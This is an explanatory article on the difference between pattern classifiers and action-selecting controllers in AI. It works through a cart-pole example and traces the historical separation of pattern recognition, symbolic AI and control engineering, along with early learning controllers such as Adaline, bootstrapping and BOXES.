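# Pattern classifiers and action-selecting controllers in artificial intelligence

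## What is a classifier, and what is a controller?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a set of categories, or gives each category a probability. A controller is a system that repeatedly chooses actions that affect its next inputs. A spam filter that marks each message as junk or not junk is a classifier. A thermostat is a controller, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it later measures. Many machines contain both. A driverless car, for example, has software that recognises pedestrians and software that steers and brakes.

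Introductions to AI often present classifiers and controllers as the two types of simple AI application, and illustrate them with diamonds. A classifier follows the rule "if shiny then diamond", and a controller follows the rule "if diamond then pick up". A copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence* from about 2018 still had "if shiny then pick up" as the controller's rule, followed by a remark that controllers also classify conditions before they infer actions. Editors have since changed "shiny" to "diamond" in that rule, and the remark no longer appears after it.

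That one word changes how the two types relate. In the older wording, both rules start from the observation that something is shiny and differ only in whether they name it or move it. The reason is clearer in an early copy of the passage, which uses the example to discuss inference engines (programs that apply if-then rules) and sorts applications by the consequences of their rules. A machine that follows "if shiny then pick up" doesn't need the concept of a diamond, and it will also pick up bottle glass and foil. In the newer wording, the controller's rule starts from the classifier's conclusion, so recognition and action become successive stages of a pipeline. Whether a designer loses anything by building the pipeline depends on the probabilities and on the effort and benefit of picking up the stone, since one that is probably glass may still be worth picking up.

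There is a good practical argument for sorting observations into categories before choosing an action. *11 - Classification*, a set of university lecture notes, starts from the size of the mapping between what a machine perceives and what it does. A set of n yes-or-no observations has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 20 observations give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. A machine with limited memory and little time to respond can't store a separate action for each combination. If it first sorts the combinations into a few dozen categories, it needs only a few dozen rules for acting. This helps only if each category groups situations that call for the same action, and it is easy to pick categories that don't.

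### The formal definitions

In *What is AI?*, Warren Powell of Princeton University makes much the same division in the language of applied mathematics. He distinguishes between using data to make estimates and making decisions that interact with the environment. His three kinds of estimate are inference (how worn is this machine?), prediction (how much snow will fall?), and classification, which he describes as the kind that tends to have right and wrong answers.

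Written out, a classifier is a function f(x) → y, where x is an input such as a photograph and y is a category. In supervised learning, the usual way to train one, the designer collects many inputs together with their correct answers. The correct answer supplied with a training example is its label. The function contains adjustable numbers, θ, and training is a search for the values of θ that bring its answers closest to the labels. Where the answers are quantities, such as sales at a given price, Powell writes the search as

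min over θ of Σₙ [yⁿ − f(xⁿ|θ)]²

which is the sum of the squared gaps between label and answer over all the examples. For categories the measure that finally matters is simpler:

error(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from a population D

Here D stands for all the inputs the classifier will meet, with their true answers. Nobody has all of D, so testers estimate the error by counting mistakes on fresh examples. If a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples, its estimated error is 5%, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the examples were drawn independently of one another and come from the same population as the inputs in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Spam filters encounter it whenever spammers change their tricks.

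A controller needs more notation, because time enters. The rule by which a controller turns what it observes into an action is its policy, π(x) → a. Running the policy produces a sequence x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, and so on, in which each new input depends on the previous input and on the action just taken. Each step brings a reward r (or a cost, which is a negative reward), and the total over the whole sequence is the return. Designers judge a policy by its average return:

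return(π) = the expected value of r(x₁, a₁) + r(x₂, a₂) + … + r(x_T, a_T)

In Powell's version, the policy acts on a "state", which he defines as all the information needed to make a decision. A state can include physical facts such as the position of a vehicle, other information such as a weather forecast, and beliefs about quantities that nobody can observe directly. He adds that people who work on such problems aim to find the best policy but seldom do. Powell uses x for a known input when he writes about estimation, but for what the decision-maker controls when he writes about decisions.

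The important difference between the two formulas is where the inputs come from. In the first, every example comes from the same population D, whatever the classifier answers. The second has no fixed population, because changing the policy changes x₂ and every input after it. Engineers call a system closed-loop if its outputs change its later inputs, and open-loop if they do not.

A system that repeatedly makes decisions that change only what it knows still counts as a controller, because those decisions determine what information it receives next. Powell's examples of such decisions include running a laboratory experiment and taking a medical image. Powell also counts static planning as a decision, as when a solver works out an airline's schedule once. But a program that decides once and never observes the result is not a controller in the sense used here.

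One objection is that these definitions are too loose to separate classifiers from controllers. A classifier can be described as a controller whose actions are naming categories, with a reward of 1 for each correct name. The 2018 copy of *Artificial intelligence* comes close to this when it describes a class as a decision that has to be made, and suggests testing systems without goals as if successful classification were their goal. Any policy that picks from a finite list of actions can also be described as a classifier, because it sorts situations by the action it assigns to them. Powell's examples of simple rules include one that calls a thing with four legs and a seat a chair, and one that grants a loan if the credit score is over 600. Both rules have the same form, although only the second results in money being lent.

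The objection is correct about functions, since nobody can tell from a function alone whether it is serving as a classifier or as a controller's policy. But the translation from classifier to controller works only if the next input does not depend on the last answer. In that case, the expected return over T steps is T times the proportion of correct answers, so the two measures of success always rank functions in the same order. Otherwise the rankings can differ greatly, as a small example shows.

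### One function, two uses

A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge that lets it fall only to the left or the right. The pole is a light rod one metre long with a weight at the top. The cart can accelerate in either direction at 2 metres per second squared. A function takes the pole's angle from a camera picture and returns "right" if the pole leans right and "left" if it leans left.

Suppose the function is first used to sort 10,000 recorded pictures. A person has labelled each picture by the direction of lean, and the function's output matches every label, so its error is zero. The order of the pictures does not matter, and the output for one picture does not affect the next.

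Now an engineer connects the same function to the cart's motor, so that "right" pushes the cart right. (Real machines have balanced poles since the 1960s.) Pushing towards the lean is sensible, because it drives the base of the pole back under the weight. For small angles, ignoring friction, the motion follows

θ″ = (gθ − u)/ℓ

where θ is the angle in radians, θ″ its acceleration, g the strength of gravity (9.8), ℓ the length of the pole and u the acceleration of the cart, which is +2 or −2. The push overcomes gravity as long as the lean stays below 2/9.8 radians, or just under 12 degrees.

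If the motor responded instantly, a pole released from rest at 2 degrees would swing to 2 degrees on the other side and back again forever. Real equipment has delays, so suppose the motor responds 20 milliseconds after each picture is taken. Each time the pole passes upright, the motor then keeps pushing in the old direction for 20 milliseconds, which speeds the pole up when it should be slowing it down. The equation gives successive swings of about 2, 3.1, 4.7 and 7.1 degrees. About two and a half seconds after release, the pole passes upright for the fourth time and does not swing back.

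The function labelled every picture correctly, but a single picture does not show the pole's speed. An engineer can calculate the speed by comparing successive pictures, and then have the motor push towards the side where the pole will be a tenth of a second later if it keeps that speed. With the same motor and delay, this second function brings the pole back and holds it within a fraction of a degree of upright.

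Yet the second function is the worse classifier. While the pole is returning from the right, it still leans right, but the function already outputs "left" to slow it. Those outputs count as mistakes when compared with the labels on the recorded pictures. The category "leaning right" works well for describing pictures but poorly for choosing pushes, because it includes moments that require opposite pushes. In Powell's terms, the angle alone is not the state. The angle and its rate of change come much closer, and on a short track the state would also have to include the cart's position and speed.

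The two jobs differ in training as well as in testing. A person supplies labels for the sorting job. An engineer who doesn't want to write the rule for the pushing job by hand has two main options.

One is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of a competent performer. A skilled operator balances the pole for an hour while a computer stores each moment together with the operator's push, and the pushes then serve as labels. This is ordinary supervised learning until the policy takes over and its pushes start to move the pole. If the operator never let the pole lean by more than 2 degrees, the recordings contain no example of a pole at 7 degrees, but the policy's slightly wrong pushes may well tilt it that far. This is distribution shift again, but here the system's own actions cause it.

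The other is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from the rewards that follow its own actions. The engineer might award one point for every fiftieth of a second that the pole stays up, and let the computer try different policies. Nobody then has to know the right push at any moment, but the feedback contains much less information. A run that lasts two and a half seconds contains 125 pushes and earns 125 points, and that total doesn't show which pushes made the pole fall.

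### Three properties that tell the uses apart

The same function can serve as a classifier or a controller, so the distinction must depend on the setup around the function. Three properties of that setup matter most.

One difference is the source of the feedback. It may come from a person who knows the correct answer, or from the world, which returns only the consequences of the system's actions. A label gives the learner the correct output, while a reward scores the output the learner produced and gives no information about the alternatives.

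Labels and rewards also differ in when they arrive. Each example comes with its own label, but a reward may come after a long series of actions, and the learner then has to work out how much each action contributed.

A controller is, by definition, a system whose outputs change its inputs. The other two properties often accompany this one, but not always. In imitation learning, for example, a person supplies an immediate answer for every example, and the system's outputs start to affect its inputs only after training ends.

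| Task | Who or what supplies the feedback | When it arrives | Do outputs change later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pole pictures | A person who labels them | With each example | No |
| Pushing the cart, after imitation learning | The operator whose pushes the computer recorded | With each example | Not in training, but in use |
| Pushing the cart, by reinforcement learning | The pole, by staying up or falling | In full only after many pushes | Yes |
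| Granting loans by credit score | Borrowers, by repaying or defaulting | Months or years later | Yes, slowly |

The loan rule is the awkward case in the table, and probably the most common kind in practice. It sorts applicants into good and bad risks, as a classifier would, and a bank can test it as one on old records. But an applicant who is refused a loan can't repay it or default on it, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. If the bank later retrains the rule on its own loan book, the training data will include only people the previous rule approved.

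## How did research on recognition part from research on action?

For much of AI's history, different people studied classifiers and controllers. This division has no mathematical basis, since the loan rule can serve as either. In the early 1960s, researchers who built machines to read letters went to the same conferences as those who built machines to prove theorems. By 1971 most of them worked in different university departments, and the International Joint Conference on AI had decided to reject papers that dealt only with recognition.

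Allen Newell, a Carnegie-Mellon researcher who had taken part in AI research since it began in the mid-1950s, gives an account of the separation in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). He tells the history of the field as a series of disputes, such as symbols versus numbers, or toy tasks versus real ones. His table of these has 36 entries, some of which are old disputes that came back in a later decade. "Problem-solving versus recognition" appears three times, for 1955–65, for 1965–75 and from 1980 onwards, but the table has no entry for classifying versus controlling.

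Newell belonged to one of the camps he describes. He had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, with J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, and he warns readers that he is a partisan as well as a participant. He also admits that his dates are very approximate. He first issued the essay as a technical report, Newell (1982). In its abstract, he offered the essay as a source document for historians, not as a proper history.

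Newell shows his partisanship when he writes that AI split from pattern recognition, because this wording reserves the name "AI" for his own side. In 1960 the name could cover both. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky's survey for the Institute of Radio Engineers, divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

### Four choices that lined up

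According to Newell, four disputes that began around 1955 sorted researchers into two camps. The most far-reaching was over how to describe an intelligent system. One camp followed physics and engineering, and used equations relating continuous quantities such as voltages and probabilities. The other used the computer program itself as the description, with the system's state represented by symbols stored in lists and other data structures.

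AI researchers were proud that their programs contained no multiplications, at a time when other computer users measured the size of a calculation by counting them. Newell thinks the choice between the two kinds of system mattered so much because scientists can hardly compare theories of one kind with theories of the other. He adds that scientists' sense of which problems are important or solvable comes from the kind of system they know.

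Researchers who worked with continuous quantities mostly built machines to recognise printed characters, speech and pictures, while those who worked with programs chose games, puzzles and proofs. Naming a letter seemed trivial to the AI community compared with proving a theorem. An opposite view also developed, that reasoning was the easy part to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were harder and more fundamental. Newell calls this view a myth, in one of the passages that show his allegiance.

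The camps also looked to different sciences for guidance, with recognition researchers studying the nervous system and the AI community studying the psychology of human problem-solving. Newell is clear that the AI community chose symbolic systems before it turned to psychology. Psychologists of the period mostly described behaviour as links between stimulus and response, which resemble a network more than a program, and it was AI researchers who brought symbolic systems into psychology. Researchers who took the continuous approach could imitate the nervous system when progress was slow. A rival attempt to describe intelligence as logic circuits had no such model, and it had almost died out by the mid-1960s.

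Finally, the camps disagreed about learning. Recognition researchers, and a related group who studied "self-organizing systems", wanted machines that improved with experience, while the AI community concentrated on programs that could already perform some difficult task.

Four two-way choices allow sixteen combinations, and Newell recalls that people with many different views attended the same rather chaotic conferences in the early 1960s. Until the mid-1950s the leading approach had been cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its followers had firm views on only two of the four choices, favouring continuous quantities and looking to the nervous system for ideas. By about 1965 most researchers had settled on one of two combinations. Some drew on neurophysiology to build continuous systems that learned to recognise things, while others drew on psychology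 to write symbolic programs that solved problems.

### A perceptron and a theorem prover

Newell's model case for the recognition camp is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It has a grid of light sensors, which Rosenblatt called a retina, and a layer of units wired to randomly chosen points on the grid. Each unit adds the signals from some of its points, subtracts the signals from others, and responds if the total passes a threshold. A final unit then takes a weighted sum of these responses:

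output = 1 if w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x) > t, and otherwise 0

Here x is the picture, φᵢ(x) is 1 if unit i responds and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight on that unit, and t is the final threshold. Training adjusts the weights using labelled pictures.

Minsky explains why a weighted sum is a sensible way to classify. Suppose that property i appears in a fraction pᵢⱼ of the pictures in class j, that class j makes up a fraction fⱼ of all pictures, and that within each class the properties are independent of one another. The most probable class for a given picture is then the one with the highest value of

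log fⱼ + (sum of log pᵢⱼ over the properties present) + (sum of log(1 − pᵢⱼ) over the properties absent)

Each property adds separate evidence. If a horizontal bar appears in 90% of A's and 5% of O's, for example, seeing a bar multiplies the odds of A over O by 18. A machine can learn these percentages by keeping a running count of how often each property appears in labelled examples of each letter.

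The argument depends on the properties being independent. Without independence, Minsky points out, a general solution needs a separate unit for every combination of properties, or 2ⁿ units for n properties. The same growth makes it impossible to store an action for every combination of observations. He also thought that a randomly wired network could probably never learn a category such as "figures having two separated parts". A tiny gap can turn one part into two, but whether it does depends on how the lines connect elsewhere in the picture, so adding up separate clues cannot determine whether a figure belongs to the category. He granted that very simple properties did surprisingly well on printed characters once a machine had standardised their size and position.

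The Logic Theorist, by contrast, proves theorems in a system of logic with five axioms and three rules of inference. It works backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the new one follows in a single step. If it finds one, it has a proof. Otherwise it may find other expressions from which the theorem would follow. It quickly tries to prove each of these, adds any it fails to prove to a list of subproblems, and later applies its full procedure to each item on the list.

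A perceptron does a fixed amount of arithmetic and outputs a category. The Logic Theorist searches for a proof, which takes an unpredictable number of steps and may never finish. The difficulty in such searches is the number of possibilities. Minsky estimates that there are about 10⁴⁰ paths through a game of checkers and about 10¹²⁰ through a game of chess, so most of the effort goes into rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to ignore.

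Neither machine is a controller in the sense used here. The Logic Theorist makes many choices, but they only rearrange expressions in its own memory. A checkers program comes closer, because its moves affect the positions it faces later. In the 1960s, "problem-solving" therefore covered some controllers and many systems that did not act on anything outside themselves.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the most successful of its time and one of the AI community's best programs, also shows that the four choices didn't have to go together. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, as a problem-solver would. It judged the resulting positions with the same kind of arithmetic as a perceptron, a weighted sum of properties such as mobility and control of the centre, and it learned the weights from experience. Minsky considered it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched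 average human ability.

### Recognition as a servant of action

Minsky's survey suggests a different relation between recognition and action from the one the two camps settled into. He argues that any powerful problem-solving program will contain several methods and can't practically try them all, so it has to recognise what kind of problem it faces in order to pick one. The need to choose among actions therefore makes classification necessary and determines which categories are useful, since "distinctions which cannot be exploited are not worth recognizing."

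Minsky describes how a program could choose a method for solving a problem. It first tests the problem for a fixed series of yes-or-no properties and writes the answers as a string of ones and zeros, which he calls the problem's Character. For drawings, the properties might be "has straight sides", "is connected" and "contains a loop", so a square is (1, 1, 1) and a circle is (0, 1, 1). The program then looks up the Character in a table that lists the methods most likely to work on problems of that kind. The programmer can fill in the table, or the machine can build it from experience.

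Minsky's standard is a stricter version of the usual advice to sort observations before acting. By that standard, "leaning right" is a poor category for a machine that balances a pole. The ideal category would be "problems that this method can solve". But a program can't test whether a problem belongs to that category by running the method, because it needs the category to decide whether to run the method. Designers therefore have to use approximations that are quick to check but sometimes wrong.

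Minsky also thought that naming a category was often not enough. A machine that can recognise a chair and a table should also be able to report that both are present and how they are arranged. To do that, it has to divide the scene into parts and build a description. According to Newell, AI researchers took up recognition again from 1965, through robotics, and used descriptions of this kind.

The survey included recognition research in AI, but treated the recogniser as a component of a larger system. Researchers who had devoted their careers to recognisers might reasonably have found this unattractive, especially as the survey also dismissed random networks.

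### The departments and the 1971 decision

Universities were setting up computer science departments in the mid-1960s, just as the camps were separating. Newell recalls that these departments dealt almost entirely with software at first, while hardware stayed in electrical engineering. Researchers who described intelligence in continuous terms ended up in electrical engineering, and those who described it in terms of programs ended up in computer science. The camps were also losing a link between them, the analog computer, which represents quantities by voltages or currents. Analog computers had once been the equals of digital machines, but by 1970 "computer" meant a digital one.

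The formal break came in 1971, at the second International Joint Conference on AI in London, with the decision to accept no more "pure pattern-recognition papers". Newell takes this as confirmation that the separation was already complete by about 1965. He doesn't cite a record of the decision or give the reasons for it. Varshney's *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018) repeats the story on Newell's authority, so it isn't independent confirmation.

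The word "pure" meant that the rule still allowed papers about recognition as part of a larger system, and by then laboratories at MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute were connecting cameras to robots. The rule is at least consistent with Minsky's view that recognition belongs in AI when it serves a further purpose.

Recognition researchers had conferences to attend besides the AI meetings. Varshney lists those of the electrical engineers, where they met control theorists, information theorists and statisticians, and new ones on pattern recognition, computer vision and neural networks, which developed separately from the AI meetings.

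### The third community

The engineers who built controllers for aircraft and factories mostly belonged to neither the recognition camp nor the action camp. They formed a third community, control engineering, whose mathematics was closer to that of the recognition researchers.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the connection. An adaptive controller is one that adjusts its own settings while it runs. Aircraft designers of the 1950s wanted such controllers because a fast aircraft responds differently at different speeds and heights, so a fixed autopilot works well only in a narrow range of conditions. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule. The designer specifies how the aircraft ought to respond to a command, and the system measures the error e, the difference between the actual response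 and the desired one. It then changes each adjustable number θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

where k is a positive constant that sets the speed of adjustment. Since e · ∂e/∂θ is the slope of ½e², the rule always moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Now take a recogniser whose output is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and whose label is y. Its error is e = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − y, and the slope of e with respect to the weight wᵢ is simply xᵢ. Reducing the squared error in the same way gives

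change in wᵢ = −k · e · xᵢ

This is the standard rule for training such a recogniser. By 1964 Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer who also built adaptive controllers, was pointing out that recognition and control shared a method. Some contemporaries even saw the perceptron as a branch of control. *Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1979) describes it as an attempt to train recognition networks with the techniques of adaptive control. The paper also classes Samuel's checkers program as adaptive control, and divides all research on learning machines into three approaches: adaptive control, pattern recognition and AI.

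| Around 1965 | Pattern recognition | Symbolic AI | Control engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Reading printed characters | Proving theorems, playing games | Making an aircraft follow commands |
| Description of the system | Continuous quantities, often with probabilities | Programs that manipulate symbols | Differential equations |
| What changes with experience | Weights | Usually nothing | The settings of an adaptive controller |
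| Main worry | Wrong labels | Too many possibilities to search | Instability |

The last row shows where research on control and research on recognition diverged. The MIT rule could make a system unstable, especially if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. From the mid-1960s, control researchers therefore turned from following the slope of the error to methods that came with proofs of stability. A recogniser that trains on a fixed set of pictures doesn't face this danger, because a bad adjustment gives wrong answers but doesn't change the pictures.

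Some control engineers noticed how much they had in common with the other groups. In February 1971, a few months before the London conference, Fu (1971) presented his subject as an intersection of AI and automatic control in *Learning control systems and intelligent control systems*. His earlier review, *Learning control systems*, which reached a wider audience as Fu (1986), lists five learning schemes, starting with trainable controllers built from pattern classifiers. Fu complained of a "terminology war" over words such as "adaptive" and "learning". According to *Intelligent Learning Control*, control papers of that period also used the term "pattern recognition", and nobody agreed on how these terms were related.

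The most explicit appeal from the control side came a decade later, in a lecture that Alan Willsky of MIT gave to a large conference of control researchers in December 1981. He published it as *Some Solutions, Some Problems, and Some Questions* (Willsky, 1982). In a passage that Varshney quotes, he called AI and control a "natural marriage". He said that AI researchers knew how to break enormously complex problems into smaller ones, while control researchers solved small, precisely specified problems and could measure how good their solutions were. He thought a dialogue between them might be very fruitful. His proposal suggests that there was little such dialogue at the time.

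### Technical and social reasons

The separation was partly technical. A weighted sum can quickly classify a blurred letter and improve with examples, but nobody knew how to make one produce a proof. A program that manipulates lists can do that, but it has no natural way to handle a smudged image. Newell says each camp worked on the task its kind of system made easiest. He also remarks that serious AI began about when computers reached 4K of memory, and a machine of that size had little room for both a recogniser and a problem-solver. The control engineers' concern with stability was also technical, since an unstable autopilot can destroy an aircraft.

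These reasons explain why a researcher in 1960 would pair a certain task with a certain kind of system, but not why the other two choices followed. Samuel's program showed that a problem-solver could learn, and according to Newell, the psychology of the day had no special link to symbols. Recognition researchers and AI researchers also had no technical need to stop meeting. Newell thought that "by almost any account" recognition and AI should have been a single field, and he blamed their separation largely on the initial choice between continuous and symbolic descriptions.

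Departments and conferences then kept the two fields apart. Willsky described how this happens in his own field. People at a conference who share an outlook have little reason to question how they frame their problems, so they mostly present solutions. Students take over lines of research without learning why they began, and because academic generations are short, the original purpose can soon be lost. He was speaking from experience and had no data, but the same thing could easily have happened in the other two communities.

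One argument for the separation is that specialists often make faster progress when left alone. But Buchanan and colleagues observed that each community had its own meanings for words such as "learning" and "adaptation", which made it hard to notice when two communities were working on the same problem.

### The merger

The split between recognition research and symbolic AI mostly ended in the 2010s. Varshney measured the change by counting papers with "neural" in the title at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of AI, a traditional venue for symbolic work.

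| Year | Accepted papers with "neural" in the title |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 |
| 2014 | 6 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | 30 |
| 2017 | 29 |
| 2018 | 92 |

These are raw counts, so part of the rise may reflect a growing conference, though growth alone is unlikely to explain an increase from none to 92. Varshney attributes the change to hype. He argues that a purely intellectual merger would have started earlier, because a type of network called the Boltzmann machine had long linked neural networks to graphical models, a probabilistic method that AI researchers already accepted. But he also reports that bigger datasets and faster processors had made deep neural networks far more accurate. AI researchers may have been impressed by those results, which would also explain the timing.

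Varshney's own career is a small example of how much the AI label depended on institutions. He trained as an electrical engineer and worked on supervised learning at IBM. At the end of 2017, after a reorganisation, IBM began to count him as an AI researcher, though the content of his research had not changed. The following year, the conference that had turned away pure pattern-recognition papers in 1971 met alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning.

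Varshney declared the reunion with the descendants of cybernetics nearly complete, but his evidence mostly concerns neural networks. Control engineering remained more independent. Reinforcement learning had connected it to AI since the early 1990s, but in 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov still described the machine learning and control communities as separate.

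## Why was it harder to train a machine to act than to recognise?

The rule for training a recogniser and the MIT rule for adjusting an autopilot both change numbers to reduce a squared error, so an engineer who knew both could reasonably expect a trained recogniser to work as a controller too. In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford trained one to balance a broom, but it learned only because a controller that could already balance the broom supplied the right answers. Researchers took another twenty years to find a good way of training a controller without such answers.

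### Adaline and the broom balancer

Widrow's recogniser was the Adaline (short for "adaptive linear"), a machine about the size of a lunch pail. As Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, describe it, the operator sets up a crude picture on a four-by-four array of toggle switches. Each switch supplies an input xᵢ of +1 or −1. Like a perceptron, the machine then works out a weighted sum:

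s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

The answer is +1 if s is above zero and −1 otherwise, so the extra weight w₀ sets the threshold. One more switch holds the label y, which is also +1 or −1. During training the operator reads the error, e = s − y, from a meter and then adjusts all 17 weights by the standard rule, with k set to 1/17:

change in wᵢ = −e · xᵢ / 17

where x₀ is always +1. Suppose a picture gives a sum of 0.36 and its label is −1. The error is 1.36, so each weight moves by 0.08, down where the input is +1 and up where it is −1. Every one of the 17 changes lowers the sum by 0.08, which brings it to exactly −1. Training on the next picture partly undoes this, so the operator goes round the pictures until the errors stay small. Widrow and Hoff report that ten to twenty patterns were usually enough.

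A single weighted sum can't separate patterns in every possible way. With two inputs, there are 16 ways to sort the four possible patterns into two classes, and an Adaline can learn 14 of them. The proportion falls quickly as inputs are added. For six inputs, *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices* (McGahan and Treado, 1964) gives the number it can learn as about 15 million out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

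Widrow thought this was enough for control. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists two papers from 1964, "Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control" and, with F. W. Smith, "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems". Widrow argued that once an engineer has coded a system's state as a pattern, learning to control the system with full-force pushes to the left or right is learning to classify.

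What the controller can learn depends heavily on how its measurements are coded. One method is to choose several cut-off points for each measurement, such as the pole's angle, and give each point an input that is +1 when the measurement is above it and −1 when it is below. The weighted sum of these inputs is a step function, which can follow almost any curve if there are enough steps. With several measurements, the sum is a step function of the angle plus another of the speed, and so on. The controller can therefore learn a rule such as "push towards the side where the pole will be a tenth of a second from now", because that rule adds a multiple of the speed to the angle, but it can't learn a rule that depends on the angle multiplied by the speed.

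Widrow and Smith demonstrated their Adaline on a motor-driven cart with a broom standing upright on it. The Adaline learned from a controller that was already balancing the broom. At each moment, its input was the coded state and its label was the other controller's push. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College describe a later version by Tolat and Widrow that used pictures of the cart and pole. They trained an Adaline with 110 weights and a threshold on 4,225 pairs of images, using pairs because a single image doesn't show the pole's speed. After 1,000 training cycles, its error had fallen to 3.4% and it could balance the pole.

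The policy was trained by imitation learning, so it could still go wrong in situations its teacher never entered. Any machine that trains on correct answers also raises the question of why an engineer who already has a source of those answers would build it. Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, ask this about adaptive filters, devices that adjust themselves to clean up or predict a signal. They say there is no general answer and offer successful examples instead.

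### What changes when the classifier is in charge

The British researchers Gaines and Quarmby (1968) presented *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems* at a pattern-recognition conference that July. They agreed that copying an existing controller reduces control to pattern recognition. The trained controller is guaranteed to match the original, as far as a weighted sum can, but it can't find a better policy. They thought copying was of practical interest only where the original was a black box that needed replacing, such as a skilled human operator.

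The standard training method for recognisers is guaranteed to find weights that sort all the training patterns correctly, if such weights exist. The proof assumes that the patterns keep coming whatever the machine answers. That assumption fails for a controller, because its outputs affect the patterns it receives next. Researchers who wanted a machine to find a good policy for itself therefore lost the guarantee that made recognisers easy to train.

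A untrained controller that pushes a pole the wrong way encounters mostly steep leans and collisions. A skilled controller rarely encounters these situations, so what is learned from them may be useless or even harmful for balancing a nearly upright pole. Gaines and Quarmby attributed this difficulty to dual control, the problem of choosing actions that both serve the goal and provide information the controller needs. Whether a controller reaches a good policy depends on its starting weights and the situations in which it trains. It can also lose a good policy after finding it because it keeps learning.

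The feedback is also much less informative than a label. A controller's score typically arrives late and combines the effects of many decisions, as when an engineer measures the average error over a whole run. The score can be judged only against other scores, since nobody knows the best possible one in advance. For example, a helmsman who crosses a river in 215 seconds can't tell from that time alone whether he steered well.

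A 1964 proposal was to reward the machine after each action that reduced a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal and falls steadily under a good controller. This gives immediate feedback while the machine itself is in control. Gaines and Quarmby objected that an engineer must know a great deal about the system to write such a function, and that the function effectively defines a controller already.

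Widrow's own proposal, which he called bootstrapping, needed less knowledge. The machine plays a whole game, and the training then treats every move it made as correct if it won or wrong if it lost. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, class this as an early reinforcement learning algorithm for problems where the designer can't obtain a dependable error signal.

Bootstrapping rewards even the blunders in games the machine wins, so it relies on good moves appearing more often in wins than in losses. This can be slow. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Over n games, the training rewards the move 0.52n times and punishes it 0.48n times on average, a net gain of 0.04n. But luck typically shifts that total by about √n in either direction, which equals the gain at n = 625. The machine therefore needs well over 600 games before the gain reliably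 exceeds the effect of luck.

The machine must also remember every pattern and response until the game ends. Gaines and Quarmby suggested avoiding this by using three copies of the machine. One makes the decisions while the other two observe. One observer is always rewarded for the chosen action, and the other is always punished. At the end, the decision-maker takes the weights of the rewarded copy if the run went well, and those of the punished copy if it went badly.

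### Two boats and an adjustable task

Bootstrapping worked for games because a game ends in a win or a loss. A crossing time is only a number, and converting it to a win or a loss with a fixed pass mark doesn't help much, because a beginner would receive almost nothing but punishment under a strict mark and almost nothing but reward under a lenient one. Gaines and Quarmby addressed this by racing two controllers against each other, which turned control into a game.

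In their experiment, each controller steered a boat across a simulated river 1,000 feet wide to a landing place directly opposite. The boat moved at 5 feet per second through the water, and the current ran at 1 foot per second. The controller could change the boat's angle every 125 feet, so a crossing involved about eight decisions. With a uniform current, the best course is a straight line, which takes about 204 seconds.

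Each controller received a 20-bit pattern giving its boat's distance from the bank and its angle to the river. After both boats had landed, the training rewarded every decision by the faster boat's controller and punished every decision by the slower boat's controller. If a controller made seven good decisions and one bad one, and its boat lost by a second, all eight counted as mistakes.

The results were mixed. Gaines and Quarmby show two typical races, with crossing times averaged over ten consecutive crossings. In one, a boat came close to the best possible time while its rival got worse and worse. In the other, both boats settled on a rather poor course, possibly because two equally poor boats win and lose about equally often, so rewards and punishments cancel out. They concluded only that the contest was not clearly stable or unstable, and two examples can't show how often it would succeed.

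Their other experiment changed the task instead of the feedback. The controller had to keep an error small in a system of three linked quantities, each setting how fast the next one changed, so that its actions took effect only after a delay. An automatic trainer could make this easier by adding damping. It adjusted the amount continuously:

rate of change of damping = k · (|error| − tolerance)

where k is a positive constant. When the error was larger than the tolerance, the task became easier, and when it was smaller, the task became harder. The trainee's performance therefore stayed about the same while the difficulty rose to match its skill.

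Gaines and Quarmby trained three machines in this way. One reached a high level of difficulty, and the other two reached a medium level, one of them after initial instability. When the machines were instead trained at a fixed difficulty of 0.3 or above on the same scale, none learned a policy good enough even for difficulty zero. The weights and the training rule were the same in both cases, so a machine could be capable of learning a task and still fail if it practised only on that task. Gaines and Quarmby obtained similar results with human operators.

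They also gave an untrained controller hints in a simple artificial language. When told, correctly, to push in the minus direction if the error was positive, the controller generalised too widely and began pushing that way whatever the error was, which slowed its learning. Adding the instruction to push in the plus direction if the error was negative corrected this and greatly shortened the learning period.

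### BOXES

In the same year, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart without a teacher. Its designers divided the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and speed of the pole, into ranges. Each combination of ranges was a "box" with its own choice of push. The program therefore had to learn only what to do in each box, not how to classify situations.

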